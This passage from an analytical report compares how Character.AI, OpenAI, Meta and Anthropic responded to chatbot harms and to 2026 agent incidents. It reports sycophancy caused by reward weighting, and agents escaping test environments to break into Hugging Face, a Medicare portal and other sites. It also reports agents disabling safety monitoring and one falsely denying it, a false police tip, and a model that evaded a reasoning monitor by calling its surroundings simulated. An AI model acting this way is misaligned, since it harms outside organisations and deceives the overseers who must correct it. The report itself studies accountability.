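This does not show that the money caused the delay. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also had billions of dollars and close rivals, yet Virginia says that most major developers had designed their products to refuse such requests. Something particular to xAI must therefore also have mattered. The company had marketed Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, it was trying to catch up with larger rivals, and Musk had an unusual degree of control over it. Any of these could have led to weaker safeguards, with or without the January funding.

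Comparing two incidents within xAI is more informative, because the owner and many of the investors stayed the same. The company began deleting Grok's antisemitic posts on the day they appeared, but left its image tools open to everyone for much longer. The posts embarrassed xAI and gave most users nothing they wanted, while the image tools were popular. The Record reports that the number of Grok users rose sharply in December as people discovered what the tools could do. xAI's slower response to the image tools resembles the behavior of the emissions-testing facilities that passed dirty cars to keep their customers.

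Technical difficulty could also explain why xAI's filters were incomplete, since building a filter that recognises every sexualised image of a real person is harder than deleting posts and reversing a software update. It does not explain why xAI left the tools running while it worked on the filters, when Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people within days in 2024.

The lawsuits could provide better evidence, because each side in a US civil case can demand the other's internal documents. Messages sent between 28 December and 14 January might show whether anyone at xAI proposed switching off the tools, who refused, and whether they mentioned user numbers or the funding round. The signed investment agreements would show when investors promised the extra $5 billion.

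## Chatbots and young users: Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta

Most of the people harmed by Grok's image tools were not xAI's customers, but chatbots can also harm their own users. Since 2024, families, politicians and journalists have accused several developers of letting chatbots draw children into sexual conversations or encourage them to hurt themselves. Three of these developers were funded very differently. Character.AI was a start-up that depended on venture capital, OpenAI was raising tens of billions of dollars from private investors, and Meta could pay for its chatbots out of advertising profits. Comparing their response times might show whether plentiful money made developers complacent or careful.

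### Character.AI, from lawsuit to bankruptcy

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to "characters", chatbots with invented personalities, most of them made by other users. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firm a16z. It had no revenue at the time.

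In August 2024, Google paid to license Character.AI's technology, and the founders returned to Google with dozens of colleagues. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, puts the payment at $2.7 billion and calls it a lifeline. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy about two years after the deal. Most of the money cannot have stayed in the company, because by August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and $2.7 billion would have covered losses at that rate for at least 25 years.

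Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. On 22 October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her lawyers allege that Character.AI designed an addictive product for children and that its chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death.

Character.AI announced new safeguards on the day of the lawsuit, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes one of them, a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when the software detected certain keywords. The company had presumably been working on these features before the suit, since they would have been hard to build in a day, but it didn't announce them until eight months after the death.

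On 9 December 2024, two Texas families also sued Character.AI. They allege that a chatbot told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Three days later, the company announced a separate model with stricter filters for under-18s, reminders to take breaks, and parental controls planned for early 2025, according to The Jordan Times. It also promised to direct users who mentioned suicide to the prevention line, a measure it had already announced in October.

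Teenagers could still talk to a character for hours. The company ended that only after pressure had built up from several directions in the autumn of 2025:

- The Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, how their chatbots affect children.
- A parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Character.AI's chatbots had exposed her son to sexual exploitation for months.
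- Disney demanded that the company remove Disney characters, some of which it called "sexually exploitive", in a letter that the Kentucky Attorney General later quoted in a complaint.
- Journalists found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she had said she was a child.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change would affect about 10 per cent of the company's 20 million users. Character.AI cited news reports and regulators' questions, and said that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It thereby conceded that a year of better filters might not have solved the problem.

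Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that the company had not explained how it would check ages, or what would happen to children who suddenly lost a character they had become dependent on. Adults could still use the features that, in Jain's view, create the dependence.

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case, and they also settled four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the suits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the agreements still needed court approval.

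Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). According to the chief executive's court declaration, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), in 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing power, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Koebler reports that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

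According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder for the platform offered just over $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The two offers total about 5 per cent of Character.AI's 2023 valuation. A court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

The bankruptcy also created a new risk for young users because their conversations became part of an asset for sale. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale. They say that 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Character.AI says it will not transfer under-18 accounts to the buyer, but it can only hold back accounts it has identified as belonging to children.

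Shavell's judgment-proof model predicts that a company this short of money will take too little care. Character.AI was already losing money when it closed open-ended chat to teenagers, a stricter measure than most rivals had adopted, so it fits the prediction badly. A court or a new law could have shut down its one main product, so its owners stood to lose everything they had left, even if that was far less than the harm alleged.

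### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI was in a much stronger financial position. On 31 March 2025 it announced a $40 billion funding round, about 200 times the total Character.AI had raised, which was nearly $200 million according to Creative Collaboration's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (2025).

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything users proposed, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. AI researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users "sycophancy". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

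OpenAI published a detailed account a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In one stage of training, OpenAI's models write answers to prompts, and software scores each answer using several "reward signals", such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

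An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90 per cent of the total score and user ratings the other 10, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

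OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite this impression because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

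A better test might not have been enough, because OpenAI had a warning and gave more weight to signs that users were pleased. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when the user figures looked good.

### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's growth targets

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

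On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and released them on 29 September. The controls let a parent restrict a teenager's account, but only if the parent sets them up and the teenager agrees to link the two accounts.

A system that predicts a user's age does not depend on parents in this way. OpenAI announced one in September 2025 and began using it widely on 20 January 2026. The system estimates from a person's ChatGPT use whether they are likely to be under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings.

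OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but it is hard to attribute this to the lawsuit, because the company had already removed the model once before the suit, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It restored GPT-4o to paying users within days because many of them were attached to it and complained, and it kept the model available for another six months. According to OpenAI, only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day by the time it withdrew the model again, so it risked losing few users.

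*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users who tried the flattering update in April had been more likely to come back each day. In October, according to the newspaper, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that OpenAI was under greater competitive pressure than ever and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

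OpenAI had said in August that it judged ChatGPT's success by whether people got what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. That is compatible with the reported target for daily users, since a company can want more people to return each day without wanting them to stay longer. But such a target gives managers a reason to resist any safeguard that makes people come back less often. The report is good evidence that OpenAI's managers felt this pressure, and weaker evidence that the pressure delayed any particular safeguard.

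### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta did not need outside investors to pay for its chatbots. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company expected to spend about $130 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026.

Meta also had early warning that people were worried about young users. Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the company about its chatbots in September 2023, according to a 2025 letter published by his office. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the chatbots would flirt and engage in sexual role play with teenagers.

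On 14 August 2025, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages. Global News republished the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

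Meta removed these passages after Reuters asked about them in early August. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said they had been "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that the company had not consistently enforced its ban on such conversations. Given the approvals, the passages are hard to see as a simple mistake. Meta declined to show Reuters the revised document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the passages.

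Politicians gave Meta little credit for the speed of the deletion. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, complained that the company had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light" and demanded that it preserve its records for Congress.

Meta took longer to change its chatbots than its rules. On 29 August, it said it was training the chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and that it would limit which characters teenagers could use. In October, it announced controls that would let parents block AI characters from early 2026. On 23 January 2026, days before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant.

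In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 29 states about $18 billion over ten years to settle a lawsuit about children's use of social media, not chatbots. That averages $1.8 billion a year, or 1.4 per cent of its expected capital spending for 2026. The required changes, which include stronger age checks and a limit of two hours a day for minors on Facebook and Instagram, may matter more than the payment.

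The settlement also addresses competition. Wilkins reports that the two-hour limit lasts up to five years, but that if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, Meta must lower the limit to one hour and keep it for ten years. Meta therefore accepts a stricter rule only when its rivals are also bound, much as each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model holds back on condition that the other does. No such agreement is known to cover chatbots.

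### Days from publicity to action

The table counts from the day each complaint became public, because outsiders do not know when the companies first learned of the problems. For the flattering update, it counts from the day the rollout finished.

| Developer | Starting event | Action | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Announces suicide-prevention pop-up and better filters, 22 October 2024 | 0 |
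| Character.AI | Texas lawsuit, 9 December 2024 | Announces separate model for under-18s, 12 December 2024 | 3 |
| Character.AI | Garcia lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Ends open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | 399 |
| OpenAI | Flattering update, 25 April 2025 | Changes the model's instructions, 27 April 2025 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Flattering update, 25 April 2025 | Finishes restoring the old version, about 29 April 2025 | 4 |
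| OpenAI | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Releases parental controls, 29 September 2025 | 34 |
| OpenAI | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Begins wide use of age prediction, 20 January 2026 | 147 |
| OpenAI | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | 171 |
| Meta | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | Removes passages from its rules, early August 2025 | Before publication |
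| Meta | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | Announces new training and fewer characters for teenagers, 29 August 2025 | 15 |
| Meta | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | Announces suspension of characters for teenagers, 23 January 2026 | 162 |

All three companies responded within days or weeks of bad publicity, but Meta took about five months to remove a popular feature for teenagers, and Character.AI took about 13. OpenAI never closed ChatGPT to teenagers.

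Character.AI was the poorest of the three and took the longest to impose its main restriction, but that is weak evidence that a lack of money slowed it. It faced the first of these lawsuits in 2024, when it had no rival's example to follow. By August 2025, OpenAI and Meta could see what had happened to Character.AI, and they soon faced a federal inquiry as well. The actions are also too different to rank strictly, because ending a teenager's conversations with every character is a larger step than offering parents a set of controls.

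We also can't tell from the dates whether the measures worked. To find out, researchers would have to run something like the Gender Shades retests, posing as teenagers and holding the same long conversations with each chatbot before and after every change.

### Why one flaw took days and others took months

OpenAI could reverse the flattering update quickly because it still had the previous version, but Character.AI had no earlier version that was known to be safe for teenagers. To protect children, a developer also has to know which users are children, and fewer than 10 per cent of Character.AI's users said they were under 18 (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*).

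But the difficulty of checking ages explains only part of the delay. Character.AI could have ended open-ended chat at any time for teenagers who had given their real age. It had treated them differently since December 2024, when it announced a separate model for them. For almost another year, the company chose to make those conversations safer rather than end them.

Complaints also reached the developers differently. Everyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery, and many people posted examples. A child who has grown attached to a chatbot is much less likely to complain about it, and parents may not know that the conversations exist. The parent who testified to the Senate described searching her son's phone for an explanation after his behaviour changed. In such cases the developer may not receive a complaint for months, and it may come from a lawyer.

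Legal risk cannot explain OpenAI's quick reversal in April 2025, because the company acted before anyone had sued over the update. Legal risk probably influenced the measures for teenagers, since Character.AI named regulators among its reasons and Meta suspended its characters just before a trial. But by late 2025 there were so many lawsuits, hearings and inquiries that almost any change would have come soon after one of them, so close timing is poor evidence of cause.

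The likely effect on use fits the timing better. Removing flattery left ChatGPT as useful as it had been a week earlier, whereas the ban at Character.AI affected a tenth of its users, and withdrawing GPT-4o in August 2025 angered customers who paid for it. One important exception is that the April update had done well with the users who tried it, so OpenAI gave up a version that might have increased daily use. OpenAI was willing to do that despite pressure to grow when the fault was embarrassing, obvious and easy to undo.

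Funding affected which companies survived more clearly than how quickly they acted. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Koebler points out that OpenAI has repeatedly raised new cash and that Meta can subsidise its AI products with advertising. Both could pay lawyers and build age checks while still developing new models. Character.AI paid for its safeguards and lawsuits out of a business that was already losing money, and its investors did not rescue it.

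## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the agent incidents of 2026

Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta were answering for products that millions of people used. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had to respond to failures in their own training and testing, in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, entered the systems of outside organisations. These organisations had no part in the work, as customers or otherwise, and some noticed nothing until a developer told them. A developer that cared only about sales would have had little reason to look for such incidents or report them.

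### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in closed environments, and they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company missed earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation, but its leaders did not know about the messages. They closed the gaps they had found, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had new routes to the internet and to each other,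 and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. By then the FBI knew about the attack, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

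OpenAI admitted the failure two days after noticing it, but its repair in early July had lasted only a few days. The company's explanation is that the people handling the outage did not know what another team had seen in May. A rush to finish the tests could have made that worse, but the published timeline does not show whether it did.

OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs, and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. In August, it said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 26 August, it published a technical report, and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own.

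### The incidents OpenAI was slower to report

Since mid-May, OpenAI's agents had also been writing on a German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

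OpenAI said it had not disclosed the event because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This reason has some merit, since a long list of minor events can make the serious ones easy to miss. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in avoiding more bad news that summer, and nobody else could check whether the incidents were similar. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. OpenAI promised to publish rules for deciding which incidents to report.

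The Australian case was more serious. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

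OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Government staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four agencies whose systems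 its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

The next disclosure came much faster. On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, including non-public historical bushfire data. It told the state after a 48-hour review, and the public on 2 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI's finances had hardly changed since August, so public anger over Medicare better explains the speed. But its staff also had government contacts and some practice by then, which would have made a second notice easier even without the anger.

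By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Cases that old provide little evidence of whether the summer's repairs worked. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases that are more troubling, and it had no satisfying explanation for them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it.

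### Anthropic's four intrusions

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its own records. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

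In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had detected the activity.

Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked until months later. The race models leave out this benefit of having a close rival, because companies in those models learn about each other's speed but never about each other's mistakes.

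In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the problem lay more in the set-up than in how the models were inclined to behave. It listed this as one of the ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic withdrew the claim on 9 September, having concluded from further experiments that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks.

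The September assessment also disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR to examine. It then widened the search from about 141,000 records to roughly 481 million and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. In Australia, OpenAI instead delayed its notice so that it could complete its account. Anthropic's approach was better for the victims, because an organisation with an intruder in its systems can act on an early warning even if the developer's theory about its model is wrong. But Anthropic's early explanation was also more flattering to the company than the later one, and it stood for almost six weeks.

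### Whether Anthropic's changes worked

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company changed by the end of August. Anthropic added software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check that their environments were sealed before each evaluation. It also paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks, and some had not resumed.

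Anthropic then built a simulation of the incident with the malicious software and ran several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the real incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. This is a large improvement, but the problem is far from fixed, and Anthropic both designed the test and graded the results. The new blocking software reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described the surroundings as simulated.

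On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

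Anthropic considered the effects minimal, yet it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The halt in July had covered only cybersecurity tests. Anthropic announced the broader measure eleven weeks later, which suggests it had first treated the problem as narrower than it was.

### Where the time went

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the victim heard from the developer | When the public heard |
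|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| OpenAI: New South Wales website | June | 29 September | After a 48-hour review | 2 October |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: first three intrusions | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
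| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Within about two months | About two months later | 9 October |

Most of the delay came before the developers knew about the incidents. Anthropic contacted the first three victims within three days of finding the intrusions, but the earliest of these was about three months old, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach at Medicare, and at least 29 more to send the email.

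The time-to-acknowledge measure therefore makes both companies look faster than they were. It would also reward a developer for monitoring its agents poorly, because the time is counted only from when someone checks the agents' activity.

Both companies had the money to look earlier, so the delays in detection look more like a matter of priorities. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records, after the tests had finished, and that a security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations. Once the incidents were public, it could afford to scan hundreds of millions of records. Customers don't see evaluations, and OpenAI pointed out that the Hugging Face incident had not affected its customers' data or its products.

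### What the companies spent and gave up

*Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its investigation. At that rate, the investigation would cost about $15 million a month, nearly three times Character.AI's highest monthly revenue. OpenAI had 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records to search. A small developer could not have paid for such a search, and its incidents would probably have stayed hidden. The expense was minor for OpenAI, whose $40 billion funding round, announced in March 2025, would cover it for more than 200 years.

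In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. In April, it also froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. These steps took time from development, which is hard for a company with close rivals to give up. But Anthropic took most of them before it knew about the intrusions, so they are evidence that it was willing to delay development to prevent failures, not of how it responds to them.

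OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

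Shelving the model is strong evidence against the view that well-funded developers always put the next release first. But OpenAI may have given up little, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and customers may have waited only weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product for a business. The news of the shelving came on 28 September, the day OpenAI apologised to Australia, and a new model that misbehaved that autumn would have harmed the company more than usual. The case does not show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked and governments were not watching.

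Investors rarely appear in the record of these months. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, but Sam Altman said in September that it had delayed those plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). OpenAI may have wanted to deal with its safety problems first, but falling demand for AI shares or other business reasons could equally explain the delay. The visible pressure came from governments. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted that it had mishandled the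 breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta calls this a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

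*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account helps the state's case, because a team had seen agents using the internet without permission more than a month before the break-in. The company can answer that unauthorised browsing is very different from attacking another business. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards since July.

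Surrendering profits could hurt OpenAI more than a fixed fine, because the amount would grow with what the company had gained. But the model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so a court may struggle to calculate what OpenAI earned from testing it carelessly.

OpenAI faces legal risk whether it discloses safety problems or stays silent about them. Bonta cites the company's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, but also accuses it of a lack of transparency. Which risk is greater will depend partly on whether the court gives OpenAI any credit for what it published voluntarily.

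### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outsiders more access. Anthropic's first agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered the four intrusions and ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

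In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic's comparison with banks is generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot refuse them, whereas AI evaluators need the developer's agreement. Redacting or delaying a report can also matter a great deal when the model it covers is about to go on sale. Still, the January intrusion, which Anthropic's own search had missed, came to light only because the company was preparing records for outside review by METR. METR's presence at both companies could also allow a like-for-like comparison that incident databases cannot provide, if confidentiality rules permit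 it.

### Employees' doubts

Some of the people closest to the models think these measures are not enough. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

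"Many" could mean dozens of people or hundreds, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But their doubts conflict with their financial interests. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, and a halt to training would put much of that at risk. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor quoted by NPR, expects this wealth to make staff less inclined to favor caution, because the share price will react when a safety decision hurts profits.

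Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic's point. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for public release, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal. Withholding such models protects a developer's users but does little to protect outside organisations whose systems an agent can reach during a test.

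## Release rules, investors' powers and Anthropic's share offering

Staff who think a model is too dangerous can stop its training or release only if someone with authority agrees. A developer's safety framework sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release, and who decides. The developer's charter and its contracts with investors determine who can overrule that person. A company can break or rewrite many of these rules, so they are weaker evidence than its conduct. But they show what developers were willing to promise in advance, and which promises they later withdrew.

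### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In such a case, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

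In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google recommended some measures for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has done something dangerous, because it is enough that other companies have not adopted similar rules.

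Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The 2024 version, however, let Anthropic accept weaker safeguards if a less careful rival got ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and turned some safeguards into "industry-wide recommendations", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

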